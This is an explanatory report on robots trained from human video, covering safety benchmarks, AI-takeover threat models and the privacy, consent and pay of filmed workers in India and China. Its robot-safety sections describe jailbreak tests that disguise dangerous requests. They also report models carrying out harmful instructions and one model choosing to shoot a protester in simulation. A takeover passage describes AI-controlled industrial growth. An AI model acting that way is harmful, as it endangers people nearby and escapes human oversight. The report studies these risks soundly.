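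Later versions are closer to what a robot has to do. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, presents ASIMOV-2.0, which covers common-sense facts about physical danger, such as whether a box is too heavy to lift or whether to hand a child hot coffee. In one of DeepMind's published examples, a model is given a video, identifies a risk of electric shock and estimates the last moment at which someone could prevent it. ASIMOV-Agentic came out with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests from the VLA, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Her announcement gives no scores.

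The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, tests whether someone can trick a robot into a dangerous act by disguising the request. DeepMind released it on 10 November 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2.5, but press reports disagree about the results. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) says the robot system resisted 99.5% of the requests when the general model Gemini 4 Argon supervised it, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, relaying an Ars Technica report, gives 98.8% and 73.5% on 1,500 prompts.

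By either account, failures fell by more than 95%. On 1,500 prompts, the newer system would still have failed between 7 and 18 times. These are the company's own figures. They describe the supervising model, so a developer who uses a VLA without one can't expect the same protection.

DeepMind also reports that safe task completion rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. Infobae gives no starting rates and doesn't say whether these are relative increases or percentage points. If the robot used to finish safely near people half the time, the new rate would be about 72% if the increase is relative, or 93% if it is in percentage points.

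#### Good answers and dangerous actions

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written questions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in writing, but in the simulation they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers chose situations that would expose failures, so 30% isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. Still, the gap between the two formats is a good reason to distrust high scores on written safety questions.

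In RoboHarm, a test on real robot arms, the company Robocurve gave three models five dangerous instructions, including putting a screwdriver into a toaster and stabbing a baby doll, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. Two of the models were general ones that controlled the arms through software commands. The third, MolmoAct2, was built for robots.

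| Model | Refused on safety grounds | Completed, out of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 of 100 | 34 of 80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 100 | 60 of 97 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 of 100 | 6 of 71 |

Fable refused the doll task all 20 times and never refused any of the others. Its 20% refusal rate is therefore better read as one refused task out of five than as 20 independent refusals in 100 trials. Only the doll instruction named a violent act, and only it had a humanlike target, so the test can't show whether the violence or the target led Fable to refuse. Robocurve used a single wording for each task, according to Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*.

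MolmoAct2's result is the most relevant to policies trained on human video. The model cannot refuse in words, and it did little damage mainly because it wasn't very capable. If better training data raised its completion rate from 6 in 71 to Astra's level, it would be roughly seven times as likely to complete a dangerous instruction that it attempts, and nothing would make it refuse.

Refusals also depend on what the robot can see. In a later Robocurve experiment, five models attempted dangerous tasks 81 times out of 300 with clear camera images and 263 times out of 300 with blurred ones, according to ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026).

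Models can also choose harmful acts that nobody asked for. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested models on a simulated delivery robot that carried a weapon. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance. Three other models never shot anyone. A buyer therefore can't assume that a robot's judgement is acceptable just because another robot with a similar success rate behaved well.

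### Successful runs that are unsafe

Most robot benchmarks count a run as a success if the objects end up in the right place, so a robot can knock over a glass while putting a mug on the shelf and still pass. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) adds checks for safety problems such as spills, damage to furniture and disturbance of nearby objects to the LIBERO and RoboCasa simulations. It applies these checks to 24 VLA policies.

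On one set of LIBERO tasks, π0.5 was safe in 85.0% of runs. Further training to favor safe runs over unsafe ones raised the figure to 90.8%. This fairly simple step removed almost two fifths of the unsafe runs. But at that rate, a household robot that did 20 such tasks a day would still have nearly two unsafe runs daily, though many would be minor, such as a bumped bowl.

Two other benchmarks place the danger in the scene. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) adds hazards to ordinary simulated tasks to create 66 scenarios. Its 13 categories include excessive force, getting too close to heat, entering a forbidden space and doing steps in the wrong order. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tests eight VLAs amid clutter and moving obstacles, and reports a tension between generalisation and safety. This may be because a policy that attempts more in unfamiliar scenes has more chances to do something dangerous.

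The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes tests in which agents noticed a danger but failed to plan around it, so hazard awareness alone is not enough to make a robot safe. The survey also warns that in a home, an action can look plausible and still be physically wrong.

To find out whether human video makes a robot safer or more dangerous, a developer would have to train the same policy with and without the video and count unsafe runs as well as successes. The video could make the robot more dangerous by teaching it bad habits, as in the tea example, or safer by teaching it the many ordinary precautions people take, such as turning a pan handle away from the edge of the stove.

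### Staging accidents in generated video

Serious accidents are too rare and too harmful to study by waiting for them. To be 95% confident that a robot pouring hot drinks scalds someone no more than once in 10,000 pours, a tester would need about 30,000 pours without an injury. At one minute each, this would take 500 hours, and the person holding the mug would be at risk throughout.

A world model lets the tester start with the dangerous moment. The overall risk is

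P(scald) = P(mug moves) × P(scald | mug moves)

If the mug moves in one of 200 pours and the robot scalds someone in one of 50 of those cases, it scalds someone in one of 10,000 pours overall. The tester can limit the generated pours to those in which the mug moves, and about 150 of these without a scald are enough to support the one-in-50 figure. The tester still needs data from real kitchens to estimate how often people move the mug.

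The Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used Google's video model Veo in this way, including to look for violations of safety rules. They compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks, or about 40 trials per combination if the trials were evenly spread. This comparison is a reasonable check on ordinary success rates but is much less informative about rare accidents, since a failure that happens once in 100 attempts would not appear in 40 real trials about two thirds of the time.

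Generated video can also be used to test software that detects danger. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) combines simulation and video generation to produce 438 household cases that would be unsafe to stage with real people, and uses them to test whether models detect an unsafe action. Warnings also have to be fast (in the tea example, one second is too late), so the study proposes a two-level monitor meant to balance accuracy against delay.

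The drawback is that training video contains few failures, so a world model may make the stream follow the mug as it moves, and all 150 test pours will look safe. The policy may have learned from the same video and make the same mistake, in which case the test will miss the robot's failures. A lack of scalds in generated video is therefore weak evidence that the robot is safe, though a scald there is a good reason to investigate. A physics simulator and a few trials with cold water and a dummy hand are worth the extra trouble because they would make different errors.

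### Misuse

A person who wants to cause harm can use many of the same physical skills as a laboratory technician or an assembly worker. GR00T 2 learned laboratory procedures from video of people, and the motions for measuring or transferring a liquid are the same whatever the liquid is for. Removing such footage from the training data would make the robot less useful to people who want to cause harm, but also to hospitals and research laboratories.

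Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) found the same trade-off in robots that touch people. They added safeguards to vision-language models that generate forceful movements, and the safeguards reduced both harmful and helpful contact with the human body. For example, a robot that avoids injuring patients by refusing to hold their arms also can't help them out of a chair.

Misuse can also come from inside the home. Lindahl (2025) describes a study in which researchers tested robots run by language models in everyday settings, such as helping an older adult. The tests included harmful requests, some of them based on FBI reports of abuse through technology, including stalking and hidden cameras. The researchers call for independent safety certification like that in medicine or aviation.

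For now, poor reliability and the need for materials and expertise limit what a malicious user could achieve with a robot. Robots will become more reliable as their control policies improve, and how developers distribute their models will then matter a good deal. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers and is available only to partners, so DeepMind can withdraw access. A company that publishes a model's weights lets outsiders test the model's safety, but it can't recall the copies.

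### Robots and the reach of AI

An AI system without a body depends on people to build, repair and move things. Capable robots would remove much of that dependence, and some researchers think the consequences would go far beyond individual accidents.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the institute Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that robots could eventually build the factories that build more robots. They describe three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots run factories on their own, and finally nanotechnology takes over much of production. They expect this growth to start after AI has begun to speed up AI research, and to be slower at first, but think the amount of physical labour could eventually double within days.

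Forethought's newsletter piece *The Industrial Explosion* points out that many routes to an AI takeover involve new physical infrastructure controlled by AI. Faster industrial growth would therefore leave people less time to notice a problem and respond, and it would also supply more energy and computing power for AI.

Current production is far below this. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output is doubling every six months. If that pace held, annual output would reach a billion after 16 doublings, or eight years. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses weekly doubling, along with limits from natural resources. At that rate, 16 doublings would take less than four months. For comparison, the consultancy Deloitte expects about 5.5 million installed industrial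 robots of all kinds by 2026.

Reliability may be a tighter limit than the number of robots. In the Mercedes-Benz trial that Infobae describes, humanoids sorted parts with 96% success, and DeepMind's Kanishka Rao told reporters that closing the remaining 4% gap would be difficult. Suppose a robot handles 60 parts an hour and a worker needs five minutes to fix each failure. At 96% success, each robot needs 12 minutes of a worker's time per hour, so one person can look after five robots. At 99.9%, one person could look after 200.

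This calculation also shows why reliability affects cost. The arms in the RoboHarm test list at $2,999 each, so hardware for simple jobs can be cheap, but a robot that takes up a fifth of a worker's time is expensive to run. Factories that copy themselves would need robots that fix their own mistakes, as well as mines, chip plants and power stations that expand as fast as the factories do.

These objections are strong against a sudden expansion in the next few years, but weaker against Davidson and Hadshar's longer-term argument, which assumes that AI has already become much better at engineering. Epoch AI assumes ordinary human engineers and managers throughout, so its estimates don't test that scenario. Cheap training data from human video could remove one obstacle to general-purpose robots, but it would not change the supply of motors, minerals and electricity.

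### Rules and dates

The main rules treat a robot as a machine, an AI system or both.

| Rule | Status | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, for industrial robots | New edition published in 2025 | Not covered |
| ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to keep their balance | Draft | Not its subject |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Indirectly, through technical documentation |
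| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | Main duties apply from 2 August 2028 | Quality requirements |

ISO 10218 covers the robot and the workplace around it, including speed, force and separation from people. The standard is voluntary, though laws and contracts often rely on it, and it doesn't cover robots in private homes. The draft standard for balancing robots addresses the risk that switching off the power, the usual safe response, can make a humanoid fall on someone.

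The Machinery Regulation will require an outside assessment of certain machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and can change their own behaviour. This applies more to a system that stops a robot's arm when a child approaches than to the policy that pours the tea. Where sensor data control safety-related operations, manufacturers may also have to document the system's data, development and testing.

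The AI Act addresses training data most directly, requiring that data for high-risk systems be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. What a robot does and which safety functions its AI performs determine whether the duties apply to it, and whether they apply through the AI Act itself or through machinery law.

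The clip of the man pouring tea might meet even these data requirements, since its hand positions could be accurate, its caption correct and the scene typical of how people pour. A developer would have to check separately whether the action in each clip would still be safe if a robot did it. Data protection law does not require this check, because it protects the people in the video rather than the people who will later stand next to the robot.

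## Privacy, consent and pay of the people who are filmed

In late March 2026, a team of young people began coming to a garment factory near Delhi each morning to strap cameras to workers' heads. The cameras came from Egolab, a start-up that Build AI bought the same month. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) describes how a tailor, given the pseudonym Ankush Yadav, and his friends prised the cameras open and put the memory cards into their phones. They found three-minute clips of their hands, their work and everything they had said. Anyone who found a lost card could play the clips the same way.

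### Who and what the camera records

The camera also records co-workers and passers-by, but often only the wearer has agreed to the filming, and sometimes not even the wearer has. A worker at a second factory, owned by the unconnected company Pearl Global, told Scroll that the device made it impossible to talk privately with a spouse and that they had to take it off before going to the toilet. IBTimes UK's *'This Is a Dystopian Nightmare'* (2026) mentions a Bengaluru barber who earns money by recording his work. His customers sit in front of the camera.

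In a home, the video can show children and guests as well as the rooms. Pronto, an Indian company that sends cleaners to people's homes, tested head cameras on some of its jobs. Customers have to agree before each booking, according to Hindustan Times' *Bengaluru startup Pronto, under fire for recording videos inside customers’ homes*. But one person's agreement doesn't cover everyone who lives there. A Hindi-language report by Zee News lists other things a camera can pick up in a home, including name plates, identity cards, bank cards and electricity bills.

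The customer pays 29 rupees extra for the recording, which Pronto presents as reassurance for people who are away while a stranger cleans. But Rai (2026) reports in *Pronto admits to recording household tasks for AI training after backlash* that an investor's memo described Pronto as already piloting training data with "leading physical AI labs". A customer who agreed to a security camera hasn't necessarily agreed to have the footage used for AI training.

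### What blurring removes

Blurring software detects and obscures faces in each frame. If it detects 99% of faces and a colleague is in view for ten seconds at 30 frames a second, it will miss his face in about three of the 300 frames, and one clear frame may be enough to recognise him. Better software tracks a face from frame to frame and fills such gaps. Similar programs detect text but can miss it on a bill lying at an angle.

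How a face is obscured also affects whether the person can be identified. An ordinary blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so part of the pattern remains, whereas a solid black box over the face removes it. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov trained neural networks to recognise people from blurred and pixelated faces.

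None of this hides the wearer, whose face is rarely in the video. Hoshen and Peleg showed in *An Egocentric Look at Video Photographer Identity* (2016) that the way a head camera shakes as its wearer walks can identify that person. Their method was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. *Recognizing Camera Wearer from Hand Gestures in Egocentric Videos* (2020) found that hand movements can also identify people. Robot developers can't blur the hands, because they buy the video for the hand movements.

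*EgoPrivacy* (2025) found that general-purpose models recovered attributes such as the camera wearer's identity, gender and race with 70 to 80% accuracy, without special training for the task.

Identifying a person still requires other footage of them to compare with, and it gets harder as the group grows. If a program wrongly matches two people once in 1,000 comparisons, comparing one clip with all 14,228 workers in Egocentric-100K would produce about 14 false matches. But Build AI sorted the public files by factory and worker, so someone who knows where the person works can search that factory alone. If it has 500 workers, they would expect only one false match in every two searches.

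Ego4D handled privacy more carefully than most commercial collections appear to. The universities that recorded it worked under ethics review and blurred faces in most of the video where people could be recognised. Faces are visible in 612 hours, with the participants' consent. Egolab says it blurs faces and mutes voices before passing footage on. This is compatible with what Yadav found, because the raw recording still contains the faces and voices.

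### Why deleting a clip doesn't change the model

Pronto says it deletes its videos within 48 hours, but according to Zee News it keeps data derived from them, which can include the positions of joints and hands. This data may be the most valuable part for a robot developer. Deleting a video removes any images of a customer's bank card, but the company can still have a record of how the cleaner moved.

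Another difficulty is that deleting a clip doesn't change a model already trained on it. Suppose a very simple model learns how far to open a robot's hand by averaging the distances four workers open theirs, which are 40, 44, 48 and 68 mm. It learns 50 mm. If the company deletes the fourth worker's clip at her request, the model still opens the hand by 50 mm. It would have to be retrained without her clip to learn 44 mm instead.

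Each clip used to train a large policy slightly changes millions of weights, and later clips change them again, so a developer can't simply subtract one worker's contribution. As a partial solution, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in *Machine Unlearning* (2021) to train separate models on separate portions of the data and retrain only the affected one. With 20 portions, a deletion takes about a twentieth as much computation, but each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. That is a poor tradeoff for a developer who bought hundreds of thousands of hours of video to get variety.

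One worker's footage usually has very little influence on a trained policy, and a policy that outputs joint angles can't produce images of her kitchen. Models that generate images pose a greater privacy risk. Carlini and colleagues recovered photographs of individual people from such models in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). A world model that generates video might also reproduce parts of its training clips, especially clips that occur many times in the training data.

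Public datasets are even harder to withdraw. Build AI could take Egocentric-100K offline, but it couldn't delete the copies that other people have downloaded.

### Consent at work

Egolab's sales document says workers opt in voluntarily and can withdraw at any time. Veena Devi, who worked at Yadav's factory, said the device hurt her head, but her supervisor kept telling her to put it back on. A human resources manager there told workers the videos were for training future employees, because senior management hadn't explained the real purpose. When Scroll asked Egolab whether it had obtained consent at Pearl Global, its head of business operations said it had done so "in our own way".

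Other factories gave similar explanations. A technician in Nagpur told The Indian Express that management described the recordings as a way to "improve operations" (*‘I’m working in my own grave’*). Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in Karur, had worn a camera three times before an NPR reporter told her what it was for.

The Guardian investigated six factories in five Indian states. None of the seven technology companies it interviewed said they had asked workers directly for consent, according to Dagens' *Cameras strapped to factory workers’ heads*. Several relied on the factory's management to arrange permission, though management also decides who keeps their job.

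In China, 易 found that many workers at Zhang Li's factory didn't know where their videos went and didn't much care. An order can pass through several subcontractors before it reaches the person with the camera, so even a supervisor willing to name the buyer may not know who it is. Some labour agencies talked about having people in unnamed restricted institutions wear cameras while they work. Consent would mean very little there, but 易 couldn't verify that anyone has done this.

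Some collectors do explain the purpose. Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026) reports that several vendors said the company had told them robots might eventually do their work. Sushmitha, a tailor with her own shop at the market, said that this "doesn't feel okay" but that she was getting paid. Because she works for herself, she could refuse without losing her job, which makes her consent much more meaningful than Devi's, even though she has doubts.

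### What the work pays

Pay ranges from a soft drink to several dollars an hour. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) describes Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, an Indian housewife who earns just over two dollars for each hour of video she records of herself doing tasks such as slicing mangoes. The table converts other rates at about 7 yuan or 95 rupees to the dollar.

| Who records | Pay for recording | Dollars per hour | Source |
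|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at two garment factories near Delhi | A carton of mango drink | Almost nothing | The India Forum |
| Zhang Li, on top of her wage | 10 yuan an hour | 1.4 | 易 |
| MyRobin's workers in Jakarta, on top of their wages | Up to 3.3 million rupiah a month | Up to about 1.4–1.7 | The Business Times |
| Contributors to Objectways | 250–350 rupees an hour | 2.6–3.7 | The Indian Express |
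| Bengaluru market vendors, at first | 300 rupees an hour | 3.2 | Newslaundry |
| Users of Mifeng's platform | 20–45 yuan per accepted hour, before rent | 2.9–6.4 | 易 |

The Jakarta figure is for someone who records five to six hours a day, 22 working days a month. It equals 50 to 60% of the city's minimum wage, for work that people are doing anyway. IBTimes UK reports that a garment worker told the BBC the extra income was important for supporting his family.

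Pay for recording would make a large difference to some workers. Kirubakaran works from nine to six, six days a week, for $90 a month, or roughly 39 cents an hour. Even Objectways' lowest hourly rate is worth almost seven hours of her wages. This gap is a good argument for paid recording, and it also shows how much a company saves when it films factory workers without paying them for it.

The advertised rate can be misleading. Mifeng pays a basic 20 yuan per hour of accepted video, plus a bonus of up to 25 yuan that depends on how much accepted video the person records that day. Renting a camera costs 19 yuan a day during a promotion and about 39 yuan otherwise. 易 earned less than 10 yuan for a half-hour trial, before any rent.

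A worker who pays the normal camera rent and records for six hours, of which Mifeng accepts four, would earn 80 yuan at the basic rate and keep 41, or about 7 yuan per hour recorded. With the highest bonus, she would keep 141 yuan, or 23.5 per hour. Someone who records for only two hours a day could lose money. MyRobin's workers don't face that risk if the client supplies the cameras.

Zhang's 10 yuan is between 3 and 10% of the price of an hour of such data in China. The company selling the data has other costs to cover from the rest, but Zhang gets nothing more if her video is unusually useful or if the company sells it several times.

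### Cameras as a way to monitor workers

Workers have good reason to fear monitoring, because Egolab offered factory owners a free "labour efficiency report" in return for access to the workers. A sample seen by Scroll identified the best and worst workers and calculated that staff were idle for 2.2 hours a day, at a cost of about 33,000 rupees. It also reported that people had gathered near the wearer of camera 02 between 2:00 and 3:30 p.m.

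The sample is marketing material, so it doesn't show that the measurements were accurate or that a factory punished anyone. But at least one factory evidently wanted the reports. A manager at Yadav's factory told The India Forum that senior managers phoned to complain when workers took the cameras off, because this made productivity analysis impossible.

Monitoring can also change behaviour before anyone reads a report. Lalita, a garment worker near Delhi, said conversations on her sewing line became quieter once the cameras arrived. At the two factories in The India Forum's account, workers repeatedly took the devices off, and the manager said nobody wore a camera for all eight hours. The trial ended after two weeks.

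Training a robot doesn't require this monitoring. A developer needs to know which clips come from the same camera, but not who wore it. A manager can't use a ranking of workers without knowing who they are. A company could therefore withhold footage and reports from the factory and destroy the list that links cameras to workers. This would make filming less attractive to factory owners, who would probably ask for more money instead.

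### Whether the recordings will replace the workers

There is less evidence for the second fear, that robots will replace the workers. Companies are openly trying to automate these jobs, and Objectways' president told The Indian Express that workers' worries about replacement are "a real concern". But IBTimes UK notes that none of the reporting shows that a filmed worker has already lost a job to a robot trained on the footage.

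Cost is a major obstacle to using robots in India. NPR mentions a household humanoid that sells for $20,000, not including electricity and repairs, which is more than 18 years of Kirubakaran's wages. Objectways' chief executive doesn't expect robots to become cheaper than human labour in India. He says his Indian clients want them for jobs that are hard to fill, such as tapping rubber trees and dusting remote solar panels.

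This comparison may understate the risk to workers who make goods for export. A robot that costs too much in Karur might be worth buying in a country where a worker earns $30,000 a year. If it could pack aprons as well as Kirubakaran does, a foreign brand could move the work closer to its customers, and she could lose her job without a robot entering her factory. The robots would first have to become far more reliable than they are now.

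India's textile industry directly employs nearly 45 million people, so even a small shift would affect many families. Amit Basole, an economist at Azim Premji University, told NPR that he doubts India can adapt its policies quickly enough to retrain displaced workers and move them into new occupations.

### One factory under three laws

At Pearl Global, the team wrote down each camera's serial number next to the ID of the worker who wore it. Workers say nobody asked for their consent. Indian law applies to the factory, but a comparison with EU and Chinese law shows which protections were missing.

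| | EU | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | General Data Protection Regulation | Digital Personal Data Protection Act | Personal Information Protection Law |
| Consent | Must be free, which regulators consider unlikely between employer and employee | Must be free, specific and informed | Must be voluntary and informed |
| Possible ground without consent | A legitimate interest that outweighs the workers' interests | "Purposes of employment" | Necessary staff management under lawful workplace rules or a collective contract |
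| Sharing with a robot company | Workers must know the purpose and the kinds of recipient | Consent must cover the purpose | Separate consent, with the recipient named |
| In force in April 2026 | Yes | Consent rules start in mid-2027 | Yes |

In the EU or China, filming on the terms the workers describe would very probably be illegal. An employer might be able to justify filming to measure output, but selling the same video to train robots is a different purpose, and the workers did not know about it. The same reasoning should apply in India once the consent rules take effect. Saruparia and Kachhawaha (2026) go further in *Why Employment Surveillance Clauses Are Void, Not Just Risky, Under DPDP Regime*, arguing that contract clauses allowing such monitoring have no legal force under India's Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act.

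Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, which studies technology and society, told Scroll that this footage is not personal data because it doesn't matter whose hand is making the cloth. That may be true for a buyer who receives blurred clips with no names, but it is harder to accept for the original recordings, since the list of serial numbers connects each one to a worker. Storyboard18's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act covers AI images* (2025) reports that the Indian government has also said the Act covers images.

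Several official responses followed in 2026, but they were at an early stage:

- India's IT ministry began investigating how the start-up Human Archive obtains consent from gig workers who wear its cameras, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026). The ministry was reportedly also looking into Pronto.
- The state of Maharashtra announced that it would write guidelines for smart glasses and similar devices, as Ghosh (2026) reports in *Maharashtra To Draft Rules For Using AI-Powered Smartglasses*.
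- An encounter in a Delhi café led to a legal notice demanding 20.5 million rupees from Meta and an Instagram creator, according to Hindustan Times' *Can you be filmed without knowing it?* (2026). The case concerns smart glasses and covert filming, not robot training, but it raises the same question about bystanders.

India's oldest trade union has criticised the factory recordings as further exploitation, according to Arab News' *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* (2026). Kapoor proposes collective data rights, because the effects fall on workers as a group. Individual consent gives workers little bargaining power. If Zhang refuses to wear the camera, she loses 10 yuan an hour, and a model trained on thousands of other people will be almost as good without her. If all the workers in a factory or industry refused together, they could bargain over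 the price, a share of later sales and a ban on productivity reports.
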